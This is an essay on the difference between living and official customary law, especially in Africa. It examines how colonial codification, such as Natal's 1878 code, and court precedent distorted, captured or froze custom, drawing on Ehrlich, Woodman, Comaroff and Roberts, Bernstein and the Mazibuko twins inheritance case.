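# Living and official customary law, and how codification freezes custom

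## What are living and official customary law?

Customary law consists of the norms that a community treats as binding because it lives by them. Much of it concerns land, marriage and inheritance. Suppose a man dies leaving a wife, children and brothers. His relatives meet, and their decision may depend on whether the widow bore him children, whether the daughters have married, whether the sons have gone through initiation and whether an elder brother is alive. If the same death leads to a lawsuit, the judge may open a textbook of local custom and read that the eldest son inherits. Both the family and the judge would say they were following customary law.

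Gordon Woodman, a legal scholar who had taught in two African countries, describes the family's side in *Studying the Laws*, a paper from the late 1980s. He wrote that customary law very often provides a procedure for sharing out inherited property without naming the recipients. Woodman thought that the people who decide within this procedure are obliged to reach particular results in particular circumstances, and that the list of circumstances is very long. He therefore saw law here, where a lawyer might see only procedure.

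That sense of obligation separates customary law from habit. Everyone in a village may eat at dusk without objecting to a household that eats later. But if a brother drives off the dead man's cattle before the relatives have met, people will complain, and the others will think the complaints deserved. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that a social rule exists where people criticise departures from a common pattern and accept that the criticism is justified. An outsider can see the pattern much more easily than the attitude behind it.

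Scholars have long disagreed about where custom ends and law begins. White (1965), in *African customary law*, remarked that lawyers and anthropologists had no agreed definition of customary law. The sociologist of law David Nelken, in *Ehrlich's Legacies*, recounts that the American philosopher Morris Cohen held that tipping waiters is custom and saw nothing to gain by calling it law. Woodman (2001), in *Customary Law in Common Law Systems*, by contrast, used "law" for any set of observed social norms, including the state's. For studying what recording does to custom, whether people feel bound by a norm matters more than how broadly "law" is defined, because only norms that people feel bound by give anyone a claim to take to court.

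Living customary law is the set of norms a community now observes and treats as binding, as seen in its practice and how it handles disputes. Official customary law is the version in statutes, codes, textbooks and court precedents, which state institutions apply.

### From Ehrlich to Woodman

The modern distinction begins with Eugen Ehrlich, who taught Roman law from 1896 to 1922 at Czernowitz, the capital of the Habsburg province of Bukovina. Nine peoples lived there, among them Romanians, Ruthenians, Jews, Germans and Armenians. *‘Global Bukovina’* (Rabault, 2024) quotes Ehrlich as writing that a traditional jurist would call them all subjects of a single Austrian law, yet each people followed entirely different rules in its everyday legal dealings. He decided to collect these rules in a seminar. One of his cases was the family, which local people understood differently from how the official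 civil law described it.

In *Fundamental Principles of the Sociology of Law* (1913), Ehrlich used "living law" for the law that "dominates life itself even though it has not been posited in legal propositions". He advised looking for it in modern legal documents and through direct observation of commerce, usages and associations of every kind, including those the state disapproves of. Nelken (2008) points out in *Eugen Ehrlich, Living Law, and Plural Legalities* that Ehrlich mostly explains where to look and says rather little about what to look for. Ehrlich's examples included young people who hand their wages to their parents and businessmen who do not insist on payment from their debtors. Later writers have often taken him for a defender of ethnic communities and their customs, but Nelken reads him more broadly. On this reading, any association, whether a bank or a peasant farm, generates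 norms, and these may differ from what Ehrlich called norms for decision, the rules by which courts settle disputes.

Ehrlich also asked how to "quarry" the large part of living law that no document contains, a problem every later recorder of custom has faced. Kiss's *Empirical investigation of the concept of ‘living law’* starts from this question. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen objected to calling the practices of groups law even where they contradicted the Austrian code. Max Rheinstein, reviewing the English translation in 1938, added that what people regularly do is not always what they believe to be right, so a researcher who records only behaviour can get the norm wrong.

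People in Bukovina used official law more than the textbook story about Ehrlich suggests. In *Litigious Bukovina*, Fuchs (2021) found an extraordinarily high rate of litigation in the province from the monarchy's legal statistics. He attributes it to economic hardship and, most likely, to an unintended effect of reforms in civil procedure. People who had their own norms also went to the state's courts in great numbers, so living and official law were in constant contact even where the concept of living law originated.

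Woodman studied how such contact affects custom in the courts of Ghana and Nigeria. Anne Griffiths, a professor of law at Edinburgh, credits him with coining the term "lawyers' customary law" in 1977 for the custom that appears in reported cases. He contrasted it with "sociologists' customary law", the custom people practise. These terms correspond closely to official and living customary law, though "official" is slightly broader because it also includes statutes and codes.

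Lawyers' customary law grows out of a rule of evidence. British colonial courts treated custom as a fact that the party relying on it had to prove. In *Angu v Attah* (1916) the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for the colonies, held that witnesses must prove a custom until it had come up in court so often that judges would take notice of it without evidence. After that, the custom worked much like any other rule of case law. Kiye (2020), in *The myth of 'Judicial customary law'*, sets out how, on Woodman's account, the courts' version can differ from the community's. Judges may misunderstand a practice, or have to rule on it while it is changing. One or two old cases resting on weak evidence may settle a disputed point, and courts may then apply the answer to people whose own custom those cases never considered. Nigerian courts have sometimes held themselves bound by Ghanaian decisions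 on customary law, although the two countries have no significant ethnic group in common.

Better judges would narrow the gap between living and official customary law, but Woodman's main claim is that they could not close it. A court has to say who owns the house, a question the community's own process may never have had to answer in that form. The court cannot reproduce the family meeting either. If it orders the relatives to hold one and enforces the result, it adds a compulsion that may well change what the meeting decides. Woodman therefore treats judicial error as a minor cause of the gap. He attributes most of it to taking a norm out of one kind of institution and enforcing it through another, and he considers it a mistake even to regret the difference.

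Kiye, who teaches law in Cameroon, accepts the argument for Ghana and Nigeria but denies that it holds in Anglophone Cameroon, which has the same rules of evidence. Courts there have turned few customs into precedent, and those few match practice. For instance, they have ruled that a chief holds communal land in trust and cannot treat it as his own, which is also the custom of most ethnic groups in the territory. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Kiye worked from legislation, judgments and scholarship, which are unlikely to show a divergence that nobody litigated. He also reports that state courts refuse to enforce levirate marriage, in which a widow passes to one of her husband's kinsmen, while people still practise it. He does not count this as divergence, because the courts reject the custom without replacing it with a rule of their own. But the widow still faces a difference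 between what the state will enforce and what her in-laws expect.

### Why colonial states wanted custom they could look up

Under indirect rule, Britain governed much of Africa through chiefs, whom it made administrators and judges. Native courts, where chiefs or elders usually sat, applied customary law to colonised people. The superior courts the British set up also had to apply "native laws and customs" in certain classes of case, but their judges were badly placed to know them. Many lawyers and judges were foreigners, and most of the rest were townspeople. No local law school existed until about the time of independence, so all of them had trained for some other jurisdiction. They learned about custom in practice and, as Woodman says, at their clients' expense. An elder in a native court could rely on memory and on knowing the families, but an appeal judge needed a standard for checking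 the elder's decision, and an answer that varied with each family meeting could not provide one. Judges still needed such a standard after colonial rule ended. Woodman roughly estimates that at independence, the highest courts in some African states were applying customary law in half of their private-law cases.

### Four ways of recording custom

Colonial governments enacted some codes of custom, and scholars, judges and communities have recorded custom in other forms. These records differ in who writes them and how they can be used.

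| Form | Who writes it | Does the text bind? | How can it change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A legislature or colonial government | Yes, and it displaces contrary unwritten custom | By new legislation |
| Restatement | Scholars or officials, working from informants and cases | No, it guides the courts | By a new edition, or when a court prefers better evidence |
| Precedent | Judges, in deciding a dispute | Yes, for later courts that must follow the decision | When a court overrules or distinguishes it, or a statute replaces it |
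| Self-statement | The community or its own authorities | Members, as far as they accept it; courts, only if state law says so | By the community's own procedure |

In practice these forms overlap, so one must look at how judges treat a record to know its legal force. Courts may accept an authoritative textbook as proof of a custom, so a restatement that binds nobody can become precedent after a few judgments. Common-law courts tend to follow their earlier decisions on custom, and Woodman adds that they do so whether or not strict legal doctrine entitles them to. In parts of Ghana and Nigeria, legislation has created procedures for declaring or modifying customary law, and according to Kiye such a declaration binds the courts even if it differs from practice.

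### Ossification, distortion and capture

People who complain that writing "froze" custom are often making several complaints at once. One is ossification, which means that a norm can no longer change with practice after someone has recorded it. For example, a restatement written in 1950 might correctly report that the eldest son inherits. If families later begin to share estates among all the children but courts still award everything to the eldest son, the norm has ossified, even though the record was accurate when it was written.

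Distortion, by contrast, is a mismatch between the record and actual practice at the time of recording. Diala and Kangwa (2019), of the University of the Western Cape in South Africa, illustrate it with an imagined conversation. A European district officer asks a family head who inherits, an impatient interpreter tells him to keep his answer short, and the officer records only that the eldest son takes the property. The family head has no chance to add that the son holds it much as a trustee would, for the benefit of the widows, unmarried daughters and younger sons who depended on the dead man. Because the exchange is invented, it is not evidence of how often this happened, but it shows how a record can state a rule accurately and still omit the heir's duties to the other dependants. A distorted record is not necessarily frozen, since a later officer could correct it.

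Capture occurs when some members of a community, often elders, chiefs or men, shape a record to their own advantage. A captured record need not contain a factual error. Kiye notes that dominant accounts of custom rarely have everyone's assent. Where two versions of a norm are both in use, an official who asks only the elders may write down a genuine version that happens to suit them. A record can also favour one group over another. *Statutory recognition of customary land rights in Africa*, a study by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), criticises Botswana's Tribal Land Act for codifying only the custom of the Tswana majority, which left minority practices informal at best and illegal at worst. Such an act could do this harm even if it described Tswana custom accurately. Amendment can fix an ossified text and better research can fix a distorted one, but both may fail to fix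 a captured text if the same people control the amendments and answer the researcher's questions.

### Is living customary law an original?

Scholars and judges, above all in southern Africa, have embraced the phrase "living customary law". In *The concept of living customary law*, Anthony Diala (2017) accuses the mainstream account of "alarming ambiguity", because scholars have not properly explained how this law emerges or why it is flexible. The charge has some force because "living" can mean that people practise a norm now, that nobody has written it down, that it keeps changing or that it is authentic, and one can be true without the others. Kiye finds it difficult to identify any custom in Anglophone Cameroon that is on record as having changed since independence in 1960. If that is right, those customs are living in the sense that people observe them, even if they change little.

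Diala proposes to treat living customary law as what results when people adapt custom to social and economic change. He and Kangwa later drew a sharper distinction, reserving "indigenous law" for precolonial norms that people still observe in their old form and using "customary law" for the adaptations. When a businessman dies without a will, a family that lets his eldest son take the whole estate follows indigenous law, while one that shares it among all the children, even unequally, follows customary law, influenced by city life, individual incomes, new religious ideas and constitutional equality. Custody rules have adapted similarly. Mothers once had limited rights over children past weaning age, but as divorce became common, communities began to let divorced women keep their children.

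On this view, much of what Africans now live by is already a response to colonial rule and state law. That seems right, but the sharp distinction is hard to apply because it requires knowing what a norm looked like before colonial rule. Most of these norms were oral, so much of the written evidence comes from the colonial encounter.

Woodman (2011), in *Legal pluralism in Africa*, describes living customary laws as derived from those of the precolonial period and adapted to current circumstances, but he does not conclude that the state made them. Ten years earlier he had rejected what he called the extreme view that all customary law is "invented", citing anthropological research that people in many African settings observe bodies of custom the state did not create. In his example of change, custom at first lets a landholder lend a plot for seasonal food crops in return for periodic gifts.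 When an outside market makes commercial farming possible, the people who hold and work the land settle new terms, and the same body of custom comes to include sharecropping for cash crops.

Practice also influences official law. Nelken cites American research by Lauren Edelman and colleagues, which found that employers set up grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and that judges came to treat these as a sign that an employer did not discriminate. Huizenga (2019), writing on traditional leadership in South Africa, goes further and says it is inaccurate under present conditions to divide customary law into codified and living.

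This is a sound warning against picturing living and official customary law as systems that don't influence each other. The two still differ when a family today shares an estate that a court would award to one son, whatever the origin of either rule. But the history does rule out treating the living version as a pure source and the official one as its corruption. Anyone who claims that a record froze custom has to show what people did when it was made and what they did afterwards, rather than rely on an imagined precolonial original.

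## How does writing a custom down change it?

An official recording how a district handles marriage, land and inheritance has to decide whom to ask and what to ask them, put the answers into legal language, and pick a version where people disagree. Distortion and capture mostly happen at this stage. Ossification tends to come later, once judges rely on the text and litigants plan around it.

### Making the record

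Chiefs and elders are obvious people to ask about a custom because they have sat through more disputes than anyone else, but they also have a stake in many of the norms they describe. Men asked how much a suitor owes, for example, will often have daughters and so benefit from a higher figure. The choice of informants is therefore the easiest way for an interested group to capture the written rules. Informants can also distort a custom unintentionally if they remember badly or know only their own side of a practice. Woodman noticed a common assumption that a lawyer could learn a custom by asking the client, a method he expected any student of social research to find "deeply disturbing".

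Even honest, well-informed people can distort custom when recorders ask them for general rules. Ubink (2011), in *Stating the Customary*, reviews decades of argument about recording custom. Many of the scholars she cites distrust expert statements of custom because they think people asked to state a custom in the abstract will invent a rule or offer their own interpretation. Better informants would not solve this problem, because people who settle disputes usually reason from the dispute in front of them.

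John Comaroff, an anthropologist, and Simon Roberts, a lawyer, studied this kind of reasoning in two Tswana chiefdoms in southern Africa. For *Rules and Processes* (1981), they read court records, watched hearings and discussed cases with the people involved. The Tswana call their norms *mekgwa le melao*, a phrase that covers good manners as well as rules whose breach people take very seriously. Some norms are precise (the youngest son should inherit his mother's homestead) and others are broad ideals (relatives in the male line should live in harmony). Comaroff and Roberts call these norms an "undifferentiated repertoire", a stock that disputants draw on in their arguments and in which nobody has marked off a section as law.

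Earlier writers had reported such a section, distinguishing *melao*, laws that a chief had enacted, from *mekgwa*, traditional usages. Comaroff and Roberts found that the people they spoke to did not tie this distinction to what a court could punish unless a fieldworker pressed them for definitions. Tswana courts did not use the distinction, and a few informants said that the question came from a Western misperception. Anyone who had built a code on it would have been recording answers that his own questions had produced.

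At a hearing, the complainant speaks first and arranges the facts so that listeners recognise the norm he is relying on, usually without his stating it. The defendant can accept that norm and dispute the facts, or accept the facts and arrange them around a different norm. Comaroff and Roberts call each such arrangement a "paradigm of argument". The headman or chief may adopt either party's paradigm or impose his own.

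In 1969, for example, the chief at Mafikeng heard a complaint against a headman who had asked for a gift in return for allocating land. Both men agreed on the facts. The headman relied on the norm that headmen may receive tribute, and the complainant relied on the norm that every citizen is entitled to enough land. No existing norm dealt with gifts for land. The chief fined the headman, reasoning that chiefs and headmen should not sell land. If a researcher had asked a month earlier whether headmen may accept gifts, "yes" would have been a correct answer but a misleading rule for this case.

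A repertoire can also hold norms that look contradictory when written down. The Kgatla, one of the Tswana groups in the study, say that a man should distribute most of his property while he is alive, so that his descendants have less to fight over. They also say that the eldest son must receive the larger part of whatever remains, so that he can look after the family. A father who follows the first norm may leave the eldest son only two or three extra cattle, too few to support anybody. A drafter who wanted consistency would delete one norm or write an exception. In disputes, however, the Kgatla understand "looking after" as a duty to hold the family together, which makes the two norms compatible. Comaroff and Roberts worked this out from the way people argued and discussed cases, because informants never explained it in the abstract.

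Comaroff and Roberts say that a small core of Tswana norms is not open to negotiation. They also distinguish disputes over a particular thing from disputes over the parties' relationship. If one man's cattle trample another's corn, the case will normally be about compensation, and the outcome is predictable. A chief described such cases, in English, as "open-and-shut". People often argue about which norm applies when the relationship itself is in doubt. Such cases are probably common, since many arise from marriage. Of 477 disputes between relatives or in-laws that the anthropologist Isaac Schapera had collected, 250 were between husbands and wives. Codification may therefore lose very little of the custom when it sets a tariff for crop damage, but a great deal when it defines marriage.

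Marriage is also where foreign legal categories do the most damage. An English-trained lawyer wants to know whether a couple is married, but among the Tswana the status of a union stays open until bridewealth is handed over. The husband's side typically does this late in the union, and sometimes the couple's own children do it because their father never did. If the couple separates, people have to decide what the union had been to divide the cattle and settle who has which rights. Comaroff and Roberts cite research on the neighbouring Sotho, for whom the issue at that point is "how much" of a marriage exists. A form that offers only "married" and "unmarried" makes people decide years earlier than they otherwise would.

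The word "right" can mislead in a similar way. Woodman observes that under customary law, whoever administers communal land is expected to allocate it reasonably, but members seldom claim a right to a particular portion. If the head behaves badly, the members as a group are expected to hold him to proper standards or remove him. Even a recorder who has understood everything he was told distorts the custom if he writes "each member has a right to land", because he turns a duty that the whole group enforces into a claim that one person must bring.

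The person recording custom then has to choose among variants. Comaroff and Roberts found that some wards of a chiefdom still observed a norm that others considered obsolete, and that the chief's court might still apply a norm that particular wards had dropped. A researcher who stays in the capital is likely to record the chief's version, which misrepresents the wards that live differently from the start. If the interests of the people present shape the choice, the record will also favour them. The legal scholar T. W. Bennett, whom van der Waal quotes, wrote that texts "imposed systems onto what had previously been a flexible repertoire of rules".

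### From guide to binding rule

Judges consult a restatement because the custom is hard to discover otherwise, and Ubink points out that this difficulty may also make them slow to believe that the custom has changed. She cites the South African researcher Aninka Claassens, who found a presumption in favour of official versions of custom merely because they are available, despite their well-known failings. This authority makes any existing distortion or capture matter more, and it begins to ossify the custom.

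Writing a custom down also preserves unwanted rules. In 1969 the Tshidi chief Kebalepile, whose people were then censuring him for misrule, announced three new rules. Nobody carried them out. Asked about them again in 1975, Comaroff and Roberts's informants denied that he had ever made them. In a statute book, all three would have stayed in force until somebody repealed them.

Even an accurate record changes a norm once courts enforce it, as Woodman argued for Ghana and Nigeria. In Ubink's summary, people outside the state courts work out what a norm requires case by case, through bargaining. Once written down, the norm becomes rigid and precise, and state courts apply it relatively strictly. Even if the wording is the same, a norm that people in a family meeting would weigh against other reasons can settle a court case on its own.

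An invented dispute over bridewealth shows the difference. A man's family gave eight cattle when he married. After nine years and two children, his wife returns to her father's home, and the husband's father asks for the cattle back. Three have died in a drought. The wife's father has given two more to the family of his son's bride. The wife says her husband took a job in town and stopped sending money two years ago.

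Suppose first that the families negotiate, with elders from both sides present. The husband's father says the wife walked out. Her father does not deny that she left, but says her husband had already abandoned her. Everyone accepts that the children belong to the husband's family, so his side has already received part of what it gave bridewealth for. The elders propose that her father return two cattle, one now and one after the next calving. If the couple has reunited by then, her father keeps the second.

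Now suppose the families go to court under a one-line written rule: "A father whose daughter leaves her husband must return the bridewealth." The magistrate needs to establish that the husband's family paid eight cattle and that the wife left. Both facts are undisputed, so he orders the father to return eight cattle or pay their value.

| Fact in the invented case | In the negotiation | Under the written rule |
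|---|---|---|
| The husband's family gave eight cattle | A starting point for bargaining | Fixes the amount |
| The wife left | One grievance among several | Triggers repayment |
| The husband stopped sending money | Reduces what her father owes | Drops out |
| The couple had two children | Reduces what her father owes | Drops out |
| Three cattle died in a drought | The families share the loss | Drops out |
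| Two cattle went to the son's in-laws | Limits what her father can return now | Drops out |
| The couple may reunite | Keeps part of the settlement open | Drops out |

The rule is not necessarily wrong. Both families might have recited it if a researcher had asked them what happens when a wife leaves, and the elders may have started from it. Codifying it distorts the custom by making the elders' starting point the result. A longer rule could account for some of the missing facts, for instance by deducting one animal for each child or excusing a father whose son-in-law had deserted his wife. But the drafter would have to decide in advance how much each fact counts, while the elders in this example decided that for this couple only.

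### How the text stays in place

After a custom is written down, practice may depart from the text, and someone will eventually ask a court to follow the practice. The rule that a party must prove the custom he relies on then works against change, because once courts have accepted one version, the burden in effect falls on whoever says the practice has changed.

Courts may formally allow evidence that a custom has changed, but it is hard to assemble. A new practice consists of many small settlements that nobody wrote down, and researching them takes time and money, while the party favoured by the old written version can simply cite it. Some judges would not be persuaded anyway. A Ghanaian judge told Ubink in 2003 that "what is in the courts is the customary law", and he attributed differing local practice to ignorance and opportunity. The burden of proving change leads directly to ossification.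 If the record favoured one group from the start, this burden also protects that group's advantage, because the people who lost out must now pay for the research needed to challenge it.

The legislature can amend a code, but Ubink notes that such changes often face long delays. A Tswana chief could change custom faster by giving a judgment, and families could do so by settling their affairs differently for a few years. Slow amendment is another cause of ossification, though how serious it is depends on how the code is drafted. The Nigerian jurist Yemi Osinbajo has argued that a code need not be a complete statement that only the legislature can add to, and that it can include provisions allowing more flexible use.

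People may meanwhile adjust their conduct to the rule. The Kgatla argued about this possibility when Linchwe II, who had become chief in 1963, began dividing the undistributed part of estates equally among the children. He stopped giving the eldest son a larger share because, he said, eldest sons had started to "eat up" the cattle and neglect their relatives. In his view, he was only recognising a change that had already happened. His critics replied that the judgments would cause the change. Comaroff and Roberts consider both explanations too simple, and they do not show which came first. Courts continued to apply Linchwe's norm, although some people still objected to it.

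A rule does not have to be written to influence behaviour, since Linchwe's norm was a series of spoken judgments. But a written rule can reach people who never attended a hearing and give them a firmer idea of what a court would order. In the invented dispute, the husband's father has little reason to accept two cattle if he knows that a magistrate will award him eight. The wife's father, who stands to lose eight, may press her to go back, so the rule could change the outcome without the family ever going to court.

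If people come to follow a distorted record, the harm it did becomes hard to measure because the record now matches what people do. A researcher who arrives thirty years later may conclude that the record was right from the start. The rule can continue to benefit whoever shaped it, and can then become fixed around a practice it helped create. But people don't always adjust to the record. Ubink, citing Brett Shadle's research, notes that elders in colonial Kenya who had given fixed rules to the law panels still judged actual cases flexibly.

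### Traders have the same problem

American commercial law is a parallel case that involved no colonial officials or interpreters. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute for business transactions, was meant to bring the law closer to what merchants actually do. It directs courts to read contracts in light of trade custom and how the parties have dealt with each other. The Code's principal drafter, Karl Llewellyn, had earlier collaborated with the anthropologist E. Adamson Hoebel.

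Lisa Bernstein tested that idea in *Merchant law in a merchant court* (1996) by studying the National Grain and Feed Association, a trade body that has arbitrated disputes between its members since 1896. Its arbitrators come from the industry and know its customs, so they should be able to apply them more accurately than an ordinary judge. Yet they do not let custom override the association's written trade rules or the terms of a written contract.

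Bernstein explains their reluctance by distinguishing two kinds of norm. Traders follow relationship-preserving norms while they hope to go on doing business, but expect end-game norms to govern once the relationship is over. For example, a buyer might accept a late delivery without complaint because he wants the same supplier next season. If the supplier later defaults and they go to court, a judge might treat the buyer's patience as evidence that the contract allowed late delivery. Other buyers would then learn to reject the first late shipment, so enforcing the cooperative norm would discourage cooperation.

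Much of what reaches a tribunal seems to come from relationships that have ended. In a later study of the cotton industry, Bernstein classified 54% of the cases before a trade tribunal between 1975 and 1996 as clear end-game disputes, in which the parties did not intend to deal with each other again. One mill told her that it would first contact the other party, go through the facts and look for a reasonable agreement. It would turn to arbitration only after something like non-delivery without compensation.

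Gillette (2004) reports that supporters of the Code's approach still believe custom matters widely in commerce. In their view, Bernstein has shown at most that under some conditions courts do worse by enforcing it. This seems a fair limit on her findings, since grain and cotton traders have detailed rulebooks and expert tribunals that many other businesses lack.

Her distinction still strengthens Woodman's argument, because it suggests that a court can state a custom correctly and still change it by enforcing it. This doesn't mean villagers should avoid written rules. Bernstein's grain dealers want strict written terms for when they fall out, and two families who have finished with each other might want the same. But the dealers belong to the association that wrote the rules and can alter or exclude many of them by contract, whereas a wife whose father must return eight cattle may have had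 no say in the rule. Many families also never reach an end-game, like the two in the invented dispute, who will share grandchildren whatever the magistrate decides.

### Why people want custom in writing

The negotiation over the eight cattle went well because the example assumed the elders were fair. Suppose the wife's father is the headman's brother. The elders might decide that he owes nothing, and the husband's family would have no written rule to cite against them. If the husband had powerful relatives, the elders might ignore his desertion and order all eight cattle returned. The flexibility that let them consider the drought would also let them consider the parties' family connections.

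Unwritten law depends on people's memories, which are unreliable even when nobody is trying to deceive. According to Ubink's review, litigants and traditional elites also sometimes distort it deliberately, and differences in wealth and power make the resulting uncertainty worse. State judges can choose between versions of a disputed custom, and the repugnancy clause in many African statutes allows them to reject a custom they think conflicts with natural justice.

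Powerful people have sometimes opposed writing custom down because it would limit their discretion. Ubink cites Shadle's finding that British administrators in Kenya resisted codification because a fixed law would have left them less room to control African courts. In northern Namibia, where traditional leaders wrote down their main norms themselves, Ubink found that the text reduced the discretion of traditional courts, especially over penalties.

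Verhelst (1968), in *Safeguarding African Customary Law*, considered whether to write custom down when newly independent states were deciding what to do with it. He thought custom had been adaptable partly because it was unwritten. But he doubted that courts developing it case by case would keep up with a rapidly changing society, and he feared "extensive discrepancies between law and practice". The British jurist Antony Allott, whom he quotes, found it increasingly unsatisfactory to establish custom through witnesses and isolated judgments. Official law can therefore lag behind practice even when custom is not codified. Allott and his colleague Eugene Cotran also argued for writing custom down because a government that wants to reform a custom needs to know what it is.

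These are good reasons to write down at least some norms, and they are strongest where the answer is fairly settled and one side could otherwise bully the other. A published scale of fines or a fixed limit on what a headman may charge for land would take little useful flexibility away from the parties. The argument is weaker for questions like when a marriage began or what two families owe each other after it ends, because the settlement may depend on facts that no drafter can rank in advance. In both cases, it matters who writes the text. A headman who has to argue for his share at every hearing may sometimes lose, but if he dictated the rule that grants it, his opponents have to get the rule changed first.

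## What did colonial records of custom change, and who gained?

The historian Terence Ranger's 1983 essay *The Invention of Tradition in Colonial Africa* shaped much of the later argument about recorded custom. Ranger thought that African customs before colonial rule had been loosely defined and had adapted so easily that people hardly noticed the changes. European officials assumed that Africans followed fixed and ancient traditions, and believed they were respecting those traditions by writing them down. In Ranger's view, what the officials called customary law, customary land rights and customary political structure were "all invented by colonial codification".

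Ranger also identified who gained. Older men appealed to tradition when the young challenged their control of land and cattle, and men in general did so to keep control of women whose work was becoming more valuable. Paramount chiefs used tradition to hold on to their subjects, and long-settled populations used it to deny rights to migrants. Shadle (1999), in *Changing Traditions to Meet Current Altering Conditions*, notes that Ranger never defined "codification" and seems to have used it to cover collecting custom and writing down court decisions as well.

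The essay combines three claims that need different kinds of evidence. To show that someone invented a custom, which is an extreme form of distortion, a historian has to show that people did not observe it before it was recorded. To show that a record froze a custom (ossification), a historian has to find a later change in practice that the courts refused to follow. To show that a record favoured elders and men, a historian has to show that it strengthened their claims against everyone else's. Elders and men may have controlled what was recorded, but an outsider could also have written a text that happened to suit them.

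### Natal's code and the head of the homestead

Britain annexed Natal, on the south-east coast of Africa, in 1843, and in 1849 told the courts there to apply native law unless it offended "general principles of humanity". The magistrates did not know what that law was. Bennett and Pillay recount in *The Natal and KwaZulu Codes* that a commission set up in 1852 found magistrates applying different versions of it, each based on the magistrate's own ideas. Africans were commenting on the contradictory decisions. The commission recommended a full written digest.

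Theophilus Shepstone, who ran native affairs in the colony, stalled codification for more than twenty years. He argued that a code would make customary law artificially rigid. This proved a fair prediction, but he also stood to lose power. *Custom and Common Sense* (Costa 1996) quotes the colony's sheriff, who had heard from magistrates that native law was a euphemism for the magistrate's arbitrary will, checked only by an appeal to Shepstone.

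In 1875 Natal's legislature finally passed a law requiring native law to be written down within two years. On 11 December that year, John Colenso, the Anglican bishop of Natal, wrote about the deadline to Frederick Chesson, a campaigner in London for the rights of colonised peoples. Colenso greeted it with "Hurrah!" and then asked, "But who is going to do it?"

A board of colonial officials and other white experts spent three years recording custom, using reports from magistrates, administrators, old colonists and missionaries. A Zulu homestead, which colonists called a kraal, might contain several wives, each with her own "house" and its property. The board's secretary, Judge Chadwick, later described the "voluminous answers" it received, especially on inheritance, which covered various kinds of house and heir. He said the chairman, Chief Justice Sir Henry Connor, "boiled down" this material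 and removed several of the categories because he thought they would only confuse the courts. Connor declared the homestead head supreme over everyone who lived there and over the property of every house for as long as he lived. Property that belonged to no house belonged to the homestead, and so came under its head.

Chadwick's account is unusually good evidence of distortion, because he had seen the answers and described what the chairman threw away. It is weaker evidence that homestead heads shaped Connor's text to their advantage. They gained a great deal from it, but Chadwick does not list any of them among the people the board consulted. They may have influenced it indirectly, through what magistrates and missionaries had heard from them over the years. But Connor's own explanation, that the courts needed something simple, would explain the result even if no elders had lobbied.

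Complaints about the code had begun by 1884, when the colony's Attorney-General blamed any "absurdity" in it on the board's own experts, who had disagreed with each other about native law. The legislature enacted a revised version as Law 19 of 1891, which made a text drafted as a guide for magistrates binding on them. Six years later Natal's prime minister, Henry Binns, complained that native law had once had a useful elasticity, "but now we are bound hard and fast". According to Bennett and Pillay, amending the code was slow and ill-informed because few legislators knew anything about customary law.

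In 1927, Parliament let the Governor-General amend the code by proclamation. This made the code easy for officials to change, but not for the people who lived under it. Officials reissued it in 1932, 1967 and 1987. In *A Dangerous Doctrine*, McClendon considers the 1932 version essentially a reorganisation.

The rules on bridewealth did not always favour fathers and elders. Marriage regulations of 1869 capped a commoner's bridewealth at ten cattle, required his side to hand them over by the wedding day, and required the bride to declare her consent before an official witness. The cap helped grooms, while the deadline helped fathers who might otherwise have waited years for their cattle. By 1929 a groom's family in one Natal district normally transferred eleven cattle, ten plus one that custom reserved for the bride's mother, so the legal maximum seems to have become the usual amount. *The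 History of the Creation of the Customary Law of Marriage*, which covers Natal and Zululand from 1869 to 1985, credits legislation with reducing fathers' powers over their children and encouraging couples to choose for themselves. It also finds that legislation introduced fault-based divorce and gradually left the couple's families out.

Women's legal status is a much clearer case. Under the code, an African woman remained a minor all her life unless a court released her from guardianship. *The Legal Disabilities of Zulu Women* (Lupton, 1975) describes the consequences. A woman of any age needed her guardian's consent to marry and his help to sign a contract or go to court. If a judge blamed her for a divorce, her father had to give up some or all of the bridewealth. Some fathers therefore refused to help their daughters divorce and sent them back to husbands who ill-treated them. The father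 in the invented dispute over eight cattle might have done the same.

A guardian's power over women became odder when they lived in towns. Rose Ndhlovu was a highly qualified nurse, and her husband was a school principal. He died without a will or a son, so their joint property went to his brother, who lived in a distant rural homestead and hardly knew them. The brother refused to support the widow and her two daughters unless they moved there. Albertina Duma, who was forty and unmarried, asked the court to release her from guardianship. The man named as her guardian in her pass book would agree only if she handed her two children over to him. She refused, and she lost the case.

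Lupton calls the code "frozen" as it stood in 1878. In South Africa's other provinces, where courts applied uncodified customary law, an African woman became a legal adult at twenty-one. This makes it more likely that the code is why African women in Natal remained minors for life, although the provinces differed in other ways too. The comparison is not evidence of how Zulu women had lived before 1878. Lupton assumes that the homestead head of that time was generally "a sound man of high integrity" who protected the women under him, but gives no evidence. The code preserved an old injustice if many heads had been tyrants, but created a new one if wives and widows had been able to overrule them or leave.

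The best evidence of invention in Natal is the idea of a single "Zulu law". For some time after the code was enacted, courts still recognised different local customs. Bennett and Pillay explain that as judges kept referring to the code, they gradually stopped recognising other customs, until one body of rules counted as Zulu customary law. In the 1930s the courts even applied it to people who had lived under Sotho law before they settled in Natal. A later case about carrying traditional weapons shows how hard it is to recover what the code displaced. The judge observed that a century of prohibition would have either suppressed an existing practice or prevented one from developing.

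### The Mazibuko twins

A 1929 lawsuit from the Estcourt district of Natal, which McClendon reconstructed from court records, is the most direct evidence that a colonial record could freeze a custom. Kula and Nyovana Mazibuko were twins whose family lived as tenants on a white-owned farm. Nyovana had worked in Johannesburg for several years and sent his wages home for Kula to buy cattle. When Nyovana died without an heir, Kula kept the animals. Their eldest brother, Dhlozi, claimed 38 cattle and 18 goats as head of the homestead.

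Everyone agreed that Dhlozi would have inherited if Nyovana had not been a twin. But Chief Peni Mabaso, who first heard the case, ruled that custom treated twins as one person, so Kula, the surviving twin, kept everything. The family had apparently acted on this belief. They had buried Kula's clothes and sticks with Nyovana and given Kula his brother's, although people did not normally wear a dead person's clothes. The chief and another witness cited earlier cases in which a surviving twin had inherited, and only Dhlozi himself supported his version of the custom.

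Dhlozi appealed to the white Native Commissioner, who asked about the past. Kula answered that people had originally killed one of each pair of twins, and the chief said much the same. Kula lost the case because of these answers. If families had once let only one twin live, the custom of twins inheriting from each other had to be fairly new, and the commissioner dated it to the last fifty or sixty years. He held that it could not displace inheritance by the eldest, which Africans had observed "from time immemorial". The Native Appeals Court agreed. It took its test for a valid custom from European jurists, who required long and general observance, and supported its view of twins with missionaries' accounts of various southern African peoples. The court called it "a dangerous doctrine" to let a modern local development override a law in the code.

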